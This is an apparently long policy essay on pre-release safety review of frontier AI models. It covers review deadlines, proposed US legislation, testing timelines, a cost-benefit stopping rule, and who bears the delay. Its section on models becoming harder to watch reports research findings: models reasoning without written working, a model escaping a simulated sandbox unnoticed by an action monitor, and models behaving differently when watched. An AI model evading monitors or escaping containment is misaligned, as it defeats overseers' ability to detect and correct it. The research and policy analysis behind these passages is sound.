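OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal to Congress from June 2, favours a deadline for reviews. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to let it evaluate those models before public release. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. Congress would set the time limit, and OpenAI does not suggest one. If CAISI missed the limit because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

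This protects companies from an agency that is merely slow. In a commentary on the proposal, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) mainly objects that the rule is weakest when the examiners are busiest. If CAISI can evaluate two models a month and developers submit five, three are released without a finished evaluation, so a developer with something to hide has an incentive to submit in a busy month. Khan would replace automatic release with a time-limited extension. She also doubts that publicity and later lawsuits are enough for the gravest risks, because neither stops a developer from releasing a model that the examiners have warned about.

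Deadlines can also produce rushed decisions, as they may have done at the FDA. The risk is smaller in OpenAI's version, since CAISI makes no decision and could publish an honest but incomplete report. It would be greater if examiners had to approve or reject a model by the deadline.

### Release when the evidence is good enough

In his June essay, Amodei called for the government to treat frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. A qualified outsider would test every model above a certain amount of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If the tests showed unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. The power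 to block would cover only those four dangers, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He added that tougher rules might be necessary if models came to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft.

Under the Advanced AI Framework, the detailed version that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, a developer breaks the rules if its outside evaluator "did not have sufficient time and/or access" to do the job properly. The framework doesn't specify a number of days. Other violations include missing reports, an unqualified or biased evaluator, and a finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

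Anthropic's scheme is closer to a power to block than to a licence. The framework requires developers to engage an outside evaluator regularly and to publish a risk report at least every six months, but it doesn't clearly require an outside evaluation of each model before release. Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests a stricter rule than the one in his company's framework.

Without a deadline, a review may never end, because officials who fear blame for a bad release can always ask for one more experiment. Anthropic proposes several protections that legislators could combine. The agency might have to act through a court, and might be limited to acting on the listed violations rather than its own view of the risk. A developer could also get a fast hearing before a judge. But the court would still have to decide whether three weeks was "sufficient" without any number to go by. Investors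 dislike such uncertainty. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a House bill with sponsors from both parties, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It contains no waiting period. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a developer to publish a report on a new model's risks "before, or concurrently with" the model's release, so both can come out on the same day.

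The bill relies on continuous inspection instead. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would have access to unredacted records and report at least every six months. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

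These emergency orders do have time limits. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, so together they could stop a model for 135 days before the secretary needed a fresh finding to renew the final order. The secretary must give the reasons for each order and the conditions for lifting it, and must justify it if the developer asks for a hearing. The government gave Anthropic no specific written reasons when it took Fable 5 offline in June, so the bill would have improved on that episode even if the model had stayed offline just as long.

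The Act does much less about a danger that nobody has noticed yet, because it doesn't require an outsider to test the finished model before customers get it. The Act would also depend on a new office in the Commerce Department. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the regulations and reporting systems the office would have to set up within 180 days, besides reading everything that developers and verifiers submit.

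A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much stricter. It would require Energy Department testing before release and impose steep daily fines on developers that don't comply, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

| Proposal or rule | Time before release | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | Up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners get the model | The developer may go ahead |
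| Abandoned May draft of the order | 90 days | Accounts differ on whether it was voluntary |
| OpenAI's framework | A legal deadline, no number given | The developer may release, even if CAISI hasn't finished |
| Anthropic's framework | No number; evaluators need "sufficient" time | An agency may fine the developer or seek to block models |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days |
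| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department testing | Release depends on compliance |

Amodei's later proposal of 60 to 90 days doesn't belong in this table because it would restrict a developer's own research rather than the release.

### When another day of testing is worth it

None of these proposals explains why its number, or its lack of one, is right. Economists would approach the question by comparing what one more day of testing gains with what it costs. Examiners should continue while the next day's expected reduction in harm exceeds that day's cost, or

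$$p\,H\,(1-w)\,q_t \;>\; b_t$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, and $H$ is the harm the flaw would do. $q_t$ is the share of all such flaws that testing would first catch on day $t$, and $b_t$ is what society loses by waiting that day. If the developer can withdraw the model after release, $w$ is the share of the harm that withdrawal would prevent.

This example is illustrative and uses months for simplicity. Release is worth 10 a month. There is a 5% chance of a flaw that would cause harm of 400, so the expected harm without testing is 20. The first month of testing catches 60% of such flaws, and the second catches another 20%. The developer can repair any flaw the testers find.

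| Month of testing | Harm avoided | Cost of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 10 | Wait |
| Second | 4 | 10 | Release |
| First, if later withdrawal would halve the harm | 6 | 10 | Release at once |
| First, for open weights | 12 | 10 | Wait |

Nobody can withdraw open weights after release, so a model with a possible flaw warrants a month of testing if anyone can download it, but none if the same model stays on the company's own computers.

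Small errors in the inputs also change the answer. If the chance of a flaw is 4% instead of 5%, the first month saves only 9.6 and the examiners should release at once. Nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophic flaw that precisely, so the rule is more useful for showing which facts matter than for producing a date.

One of those facts is what the tests have found so far. If a month of testing finds nothing, the chance that a flaw remains falls to about 2%, and a second month is still not worth the delay. But suppose the testers find and fix one serious flaw, and the way it arose makes them think there is a 15% chance of another. A second month would catch half of the flaws that the first missed, so it would now save 30, and they should continue testing. A fixed period can't be adjusted to these findings, and a deadline may leave no time to act on them.

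Examiners can also go wrong by looking only one day ahead, because some tests need weeks of preparation before they find anything. If examiners spend two weeks building an experiment and catch 60% of flaws in the next two, the first day of work brings no benefit, so the rule would end the review immediately. They have to compare the loss from the whole month's delay with the benefit of the whole month's work.

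Deciding when to stop testing is also different from deciding whether to release. Suppose the flaw would do 40,000 in harm and testing after the second month would catch nothing more. The examiners should stop, but releasing the model would still carry an expected harm of 400, and its remaining ten months of use are worth only 100. The developer should then redesign the model, restrict who can use it or shelve it.

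Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and likelihood of both. In the original example, a model that is useful for a year is worth 120 and its expected harm is 20, so it would pass before anyone had tested it, even though a month of testing would reduce expected harm by more than the benefit lost to the delay. The Act's standard could keep a very bad model off the market, but it doesn't give a developer a reason to do all the testing that is worthwhile.

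### How long testers have had

Outside testers have usually had between three working days and three weeks to test a model before its release. The dates in the table come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who compiled them with Claude's help from company and testers' reports and checked only some of them by hand. SecureBio tests models for biological risks.

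| Model | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One-week window |
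| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One-week window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many developers don't publish these figures, so other tests may have been longer or shorter. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days (about four weeks) is appropriate for most serious risks. Of the tests in the table, only METR's work on GPT-5 came close. METR got its first version of the model four weeks before release and spent three of them on the evaluation.

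Developers have longer to test, because they can start while a model is still training. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its 2023 launch, and gave experts early versions of GPT-4o about two and a half months before its 2024 launch. For newer models, companies tend to publish how much work they did rather than how many days it took, as OpenAI did when it reported 700,000 hours of chip time for GPT-5.6.

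Some testers have made clear that they needed more time. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, got its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, 12 days before the launch. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. METR said its work on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini took "only three weeks". Anthropic acknowledged giving outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 "fairly short notice". miclchen's list includes no complaint from CAISI or the British institute, though both rely on developers' cooperation for access, which gives them a reason to be polite.

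The stopping rule would often have justified an extra week of review for these models. On the illustrative figures, a week's delay costs about 2.5, so it is worthwhile if it catches at least one in eight serious flaws, or one in four if the developer can withdraw the model in time to halve the harm. An extra week might well catch that many if it lets a tester run experiments it had no time for before, but a tenth or twelfth week spent repeating the same tests seems less likely to.

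### Models that are harder to watch

Testers may also learn less in a week than they used to. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another by checking its actions and written reasoning. On December 2, 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported, based on the British institute's pre-release tests, that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

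One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. The Chinese news site Ifeng reports that GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute tested earlier was about 6 minutes. In another experiment, the institute asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts an AI agent, while a monitor watched only their actions. The institute tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

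These results affect the stopping rule in two opposite ways. If monitors miss more after release, developers will withdraw bad models later, and early testing becomes more valuable. In the illustrative example, if withdrawal would prevent only a tenth of the harm instead of half, the first month of testing saves 10.8 instead of 6, and waiting becomes the better choice. But hidden reasoning also makes the tests less effective. If a month catches 40% of flaws instead of 60%, it saves only 8 even for open weights, and testing should stop sooner under the rule, which means a model that is hard to test would get less testing.

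This makes more days of the same test a poor remedy, but it isn't a reason to release the model. Ifeng also reports that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, which further weakens the case for longer testing. Examiners would do better to spend the time building tests that the model can't easily recognise, or to watch it in limited use, and if neither works, to ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable at all.

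All this favours a mixed rule over any of the pure ones. A sensible law might set a normal review period of about four weeks, roughly what the European code recommends, and let a developer release sooner if the examiners finish a published list of tests. Examiners who needed longer would have to name the unfinished test or unrepaired fault and say how long it would take. If they were only short of staff, the developer could release a hosted model after one short extension. Open weights should have no automatic release, because nobody can complete the review after they are out.

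### Shortening the wait

Much of the testing can happen before the developer finishes the model. If 20 days of a 30-day review can be done on an earlier version, the review delays the finished model by only 10 days. OpenAI's experts tested GPT-4o this way, using versions from different stages of training. Early testing also catches dangers that arise inside the company. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. METR has started to look for them at that stage, which doesn't require postponing a launch. In *Landmark new METR report*, Wiblin describes how a METR tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining himself as an evil Claude and working out how to start a rogue AI system without anyone noticing.

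The final version of a model may differ from the one the examiners tested, because the last stages of training can change how it behaves and the developer may add safeguards late. Examiners therefore need to repeat the most important tests on the finished model, and start again if the results have changed much.

Small updates can have a lighter review. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. Anthropic would require a new public risk report for a model that is materially more capable than the developer's earlier models, or that is comparable but released with materially weaker safeguards. The second condition is useful because removing a filter can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report again after a "substantial modification", and the bill's examples include publishing a model's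 weights. Whatever the threshold, examiners should compare each update with the last version that had a full review, as annawang suggests for waiting periods, so that they count the combined effect of small changes.

Countries can also test at the same time. Two 30-day reviews take 60 days one after the other but 30 if they run together, and the testers can share the work. A second tester is also useful when something goes wrong at the first. The British institute had to pause its highest-risk hacking tests in August 2026, after AI agents in one of them acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most of its testing only around the start of October. A model that depended on those tests alone would have waited for weeks if the review had no deadline, or been released without them if it did.

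The United States, by contrast, has asked to test new models before Britain does. Kelly (2026) reported on September 25, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that the British institute would not get access to new models from the two companies, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. American officials may reasonably want to be the first to know if an American model can break into American systems. A head start of a few days would give them that with little delay to the British tests. But if Britain has to wait for the whole American review, a developer in a hurry will probably release the model before the British testers have finished, or even started. The arrangement has not shut them out permanently, though, since their December study used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

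## Who should bear the delay

A 30-day review delays every company by the same 30 days, but one company barely notices while another runs out of money. The people harmed by the delay are often not the people it protects.

### Who loses from waiting and who from release

| Group | If the model waits | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer | Loses sales, and perhaps research time | May have to pay for some of the damage |
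| Smaller AI companies | Lose a tool they would have rented, or gain time against a rival | Lose customers to it |
| Customers | Keep using an older model | Run into its faults, partly by choice |
| Defenders | Go without a tool for finding flaws | Face better-equipped attackers |
| Foreign users | May wait longer than Americans | Face the same attackers |
| People who benefit indirectly, such as patients | Get a treatment or service later | Get it sooner |
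| Bystanders | Lose nothing | Suffer attacks they never agreed to risk |

The developer may lose more than it would from a delayed release alone. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the unpublished American framework would limit employees' access to a model during the government's 30-day review. If that keeps researchers from using the model, the review also slows work on the next one.

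Customers probably lose more in total from a licensing delay than the developer does. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, suggests that end users may capture most of AI's economic value because competition holds prices down. If so, the developer's lost sales would be a small part of what society loses by waiting.

Defenders wait even under the June order, which is meant to help them. The government gets a model first, so a bank on the approved list can't start its repairs until its own access begins.

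Adding up everyone's gains and losses doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose that releasing a model a month early is worth $20 to each of a million customers, or $20 million in all. It also carries a 5% chance of an attack that would cost 40 hospitals a combined $200 million, so the expected loss is $10 million. Early release has an expected net gain of $10 million, but each hospital loses $250,000 on average and gains nothing.

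Economists call a change like this efficient if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do it. Here the customers could give the hospitals $10 million and keep the other $10 million. But unless a fee, an insurance policy or a court makes somebody pay them, the hospitals are worse off. The same problem arises when waiting is better in total. Customers can easily bear the loss of $20 each to protect a hospital, but nobody can compensate a patient who dies because a treatment came a month late.

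### Who ought to pay

One answer is that whoever creates the risk should pay. The developer decides how to train the model, how well to safeguard it and when to release it, so having to pay for harm gives it a reason to take care. But a developer that pays for all the harm and receives only part of the benefit will be too cautious. If a model brings society benefits worth 100, of which the developer earns 20, and the expected harm is 30, society gains 70 from release but the developer loses 10. The developer could raise its prices to cover the loss, but competition may prevent that.

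Another answer is to charge whoever gains from speed. A developer in a hurry could pay extra for a faster review, and the money could help protect the people exposed to the risk. The size of the payment would show how much someone values the earlier release, but it would also depend on how much they can afford. A hedge fund will pay more for an early model than a rural clinic will, and a rich developer will outbid a new one for a faster review. The extra fee is easier to defend if it pays for additional examiners and doesn't delay anyone else's review.

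The government should bear delay caused by its own staff shortages, because only the government can hire the staff. Such delays happen. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program stumbles out of the gate* (2025) describes how a government shutdown and staff cuts, neither of which companies could have prevented, made it harder to run an AI programme at the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI.

If the government compensated developers for profits lost to delay, taxpayers would cover the bill, including the people the review is meant to protect. Officials might also approve a doubtful model to save money. OpenAI's proposed alternative, automatic release after a missed deadline, costs the Treasury nothing but makes bystanders bear the risk of an unfinished review. Refunding the review fee would be a modest penalty that avoids both problems, though it would cover only a small part of a large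 developer's loss.

### The burden of proof

When tests are inconclusive, the outcome depends on the burden of proof. Suppose examiners think there is a 60% chance that a model is safe enough. If the developer has to show a 95% chance, the model stays off the market. If the government instead has to show that the model is probably dangerous, the developer can release it on the same evidence.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the burden of proof on developers because they have most of the information. It borrows the argument from a dissent in New Zealand's nuclear testing case, in which the judge argued that whoever causes a threat of irreversible damage may be the only one who knows how serious it is. If a government had to prove danger, it would depend on evidence held by the company it was trying to stop.

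But the paper proposes that regulators withhold authorization until the possible harms are "fully understood", and nobody fully understands a frontier model. *Taking control* (2023), which also puts the burden on developers, concedes that AI experts do not know how to demonstrate safety in this sense. A developer with excellent safeguards would therefore fail along with a careless one. That result amounts to a ban, and the supporters who would welcome it should defend it as one.

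*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes a less absolute standard, under which developers would have to provide evidence that they understand how their systems work and that their safeguards keep particular risks below an acceptable level. This is realistic for some risks. For example, developers could show that a filter stops requests for help with hacking. It is much harder to provide such evidence for the risk that a model will behave differently when its inputs suggest nobody is watching.

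There is also a good argument for putting the burden on the government, because officials who must justify a refusal have less room to punish a company they dislike or help one they favour. But a developer shouldn't be able to win approval by withholding evidence, so the law can divide the burden by requiring the developer to produce the test results and the government to give reasons if it still refuses. Anthropic's proposed framework, with its list of violations, comes close to this.

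The evidence required can also rise with the number of users. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that requiring developers to make a safety case may encourage them to release models in phases. A developer might need fairly little evidence to let 50 monitored customers use a hosted model, more to offer it to the general public, and the most to release its weights openly.

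### Fees and exemptions

Fees make developers pay for the review, and developers pass some of that cost on to customers. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, large frontier developers will pay pro rata assessments to fund the office that oversees them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's law has no such charge. Dividing the cost by developer size matters because a flat fee of $5 million is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million.

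If a developer pays its evaluator directly, the evaluator has a reason to please it. Anthropic suggests paying outside evaluators from a common industry fund and assigning the best-rated ones to developers at random. A developer would then pay the same whether its evaluator was strict or lenient.

Thresholds exempt small companies from the rules. Anthropic's version covers a developer only if it builds models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> training operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A newcomer with no revenue and a $900 million research budget would be exempt even if it built the most dangerous model in the world, so it would save money while everyone else was exposed to the risk.

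*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favors a computing-power threshold that rises over time, and predicts that it would affect only a few companies, each once or twice a year. Leading developers now release frontier models more often than that, so the burden would be heavier than predicted. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that any threshold is a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. The state's vetoed SB 1047, for example, used a training cost of $100 million.

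A company can also outgrow an exemption quickly. *What Counts as an AI Startup*, published by the venture capital firm a16z, mentions a company with few employees that reached $500 million in annualized revenue after about 15 months. California would then put it in the same category as Google. The firm considers this unfair, which is a reasonable objection to paperwork requirements but not to safety tests, because a model's ability to attack a hospital doesn't depend on how many people work for its developer.

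### What compliance does to new companies

Evidence from other fields suggests that exemptions help the smallest companies and leave medium-sized ones worst off. The economists Trebbi and Zhang found that from 2002 to 2014, American firms with about 500 employees spent roughly 40% more on complying with regulation, as a share of wages, than small or large firms did. Small firms probably escape many rules, while large firms can spread the cost of a compliance department over more work.

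Companies also avoid crossing regulatory thresholds so that they stay exempt. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) examines rules that apply once the publicly traded part of a company's stock exceeds a certain value. It finds that an unusual number of companies stayed just below the limits, and estimates that the rules cost the median firm 4.1% of its market value. An AI developer could similarly stay exempt by keeping its research budget at $990 million or splitting itself in two.

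The evidence from AI companies is weaker. The Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back* reports that the self-driving vehicle company PerceptIn spent an average of $344,000 on compliance for each deployment, more than twice what it spent on research and development. The company has since closed, according to *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, a 2026 opinion article in Fortune. PerceptIn had to satisfy regulators again for each project, whereas a frontier developer would need one review per model, so PerceptIn's costs are weak evidence about the burden of a national licence.

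*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites an estimate that tripling compliance costs could cut a startup's operating margin from 13% to −7%. This assumes the startup already spends 10% of its revenue on compliance, which is a lot. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the common belief that safety oversight slows AI development prohibitively. Nobody seems to have measured whether a release licence would keep new companies away from the frontier.

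Delay may matter more than paperwork to a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Suppose a large developer and an entrant each finish a model and then face a 90-day hold. The entrant has nothing else to sell while it waits.

| | Large developer | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Cash when the model is finished | $10 billion | $240 million |
| Monthly spending | $2.5 billion | $60 million |
| Monthly revenue without the new model | $3 billion | None |
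| Monthly revenue the new model would add | $200 million | $15 million at first, rising by $15 million each month |
| Revenue missed in 90 days | $600 million | $90 million |
| Cash when the hold ends | $11.5 billion | $60 million |

The large developer misses far more revenue but ends the hold with more money than it had at the start. After release, the entrant needs another $90 million before its revenue covers its spending. It has only $60 million, so it runs out of money in the second month. Without the hold, its cash would never have fallen below $150 million. It could have survived a hold of up to 75 days.

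The large developer loses more revenue, but only the entrant closes, so comparing lost revenue understates the harm to the entrant. Customers also lose, because they have one fewer company to choose from.

The entrant needs only $30 million more to survive. Investors may provide it if they know in advance that the hold will last 90 days, but are much less likely to if nobody can say when the review will end. The regulator could also let the entrant sell to approved customers during the last two months of the hold. If that brought in $15 million a month, the entrant would have just enough to last until its revenue covers its expenses. Moving it to the front of the queue would also help.

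All of these are better than exempting the entrant from the safety test, which would save the company by shifting the risk to bystanders. The European Union already gives small companies this kind of help. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), its AI Act gives them training, guidance and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised testing programmes.

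### Liability in place of review

Sacks proposes replacing review with liability. This would spare customers the wait, but the victims of a catastrophe would bear any losses the developer couldn't pay.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) tries to fix this with rules borrowed from nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable for a catastrophe, even if it had been careful, up to a legal cap. It would have to carry insurance, which would help pay victims and give the insurer its own reasons to inspect the developer. But if the cap were $10 billion and the damage $50 billion, victims or taxpayers would bear the other $40 billion. Trout doesn't regard the scheme as a substitute for regulation.

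Insurers may also be reluctant. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, but treats catastrophic risks as a separate problem. An entrant that avoided a 90-day hold might be unable to afford the premium.

People also disagree about whether passing a review should protect a developer from lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would give developers protection from some claims over their users' misconduct if they accepted private oversight. That would encourage them to join, but victims would bear the losses from the regulator's mistakes. Amodei rejects this protection in his November essay. He wants companies to be regulated and also to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and Mowshowitz agrees. This seems fairer, because a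 developer usually knows more about its model than the examiner who passed it.

### A common hold

A hold that applies to all developers keeps them from losing customers to each other, but the entrant in the example would still run out of cash because it has to pay its staff while it waits.

Who bears the delay depends largely on what the hold stops. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those used only inside a company. One way to enforce it would be to require developers to use all their computing power to serve customers. A later stage might require at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for everything else.

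Current customers would lose very little under this plan and might get faster or cheaper service. Research staff, investors and people waiting for better models would bear most of the burden. An entrant without enough customers to use 70% of its chips would have to rent them out or give its service away, so the rule would need an exception for developers that are just starting to sell.

### Approved customers

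Early access reduces what defenders lose from a hold, but somebody has to choose which defenders get it. When the government let Anthropic redeploy Mythos 5 in late June, more than 100 companies and institutions got access, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

A place on the list gives a company a commercial advantage as well as better defences. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Suppose officials approve one of two competing banks. That bank uses the model to repair its software, which protects its depositors, and then to build a better lending service, which takes customers from the bank that has to wait.

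Developers used to choose these customers themselves, often including their major business clients (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The administration took over the decision in July, according to people familiar with the matter. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme now need government approval, although the White House calls participation voluntary.

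Officials could choose better than developers do. A water utility with 12 employees may never be a profitable customer, but it matters to everyone who drinks its water. But officials can also reward a political supporter or quietly threaten to remove a critic. Vigliarolo (2026) reported in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* that policy experts were worried about this on the day Trump signed the June order. Since the government hasn't published its criteria, a company that is refused can't tell whether it failed a security test or displeased an official.

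Published criteria would remove much of that power. Any organization that protected enough people and could keep the model secure would qualify, and a lottery could settle who went first if places were short. Officials would have to explain refusals and hear appeals. They might have good reason to keep the names of approved companies secret, because attackers could target those companies to steal access, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules. Contracts could also limit early use to security work, with the developer's logs as a check. The limit would be imperfect, since a model that reviews code for flaws is also helping to write it, but it would make early access less valuable to a company that only wants to beat its competitors.

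### Foreign users

Excluding foreigners also gives an advantage to those who get access. If only American banks get a model early, they can get ahead of European ones, and American officials can offer or withhold access in trade talks. Axios reported that as of August it was unclear whether even foreign governments could become trusted partners.

The American government has reasons to put its own residents first. It answers to them, and it can inspect companies and prosecute people who misuse a model much more easily when they are American. But nationality is a crude test of danger, since a Canadian hospital is a safer customer than an American criminal.

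Exclusion can also hurt Americans, who use software that people abroad maintain. If a volunteer in Germany can't use the model to repair a widely used program, American hospitals that run the program stay exposed. Foreign maintainers of important software should therefore be among the first to get access, even if their organizations are small.

Foreign users have few ways to object. They can't vote for the officials who exclude them, and their own governments may have little leverage. *From Turing to Tomorrow* warns that if Britain imposed its own requirements, AI companies might leave the British market because it is fairly small. A British law demanding equal access could therefore make British users wait even longer for the model, or never get it. An agreement between governments has a better chance of working. Allied countries could vouch for their own hospitals, banks and software maintainers,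 check their security and punish misuse. In return, those organizations would get the model on the same day as their American counterparts.
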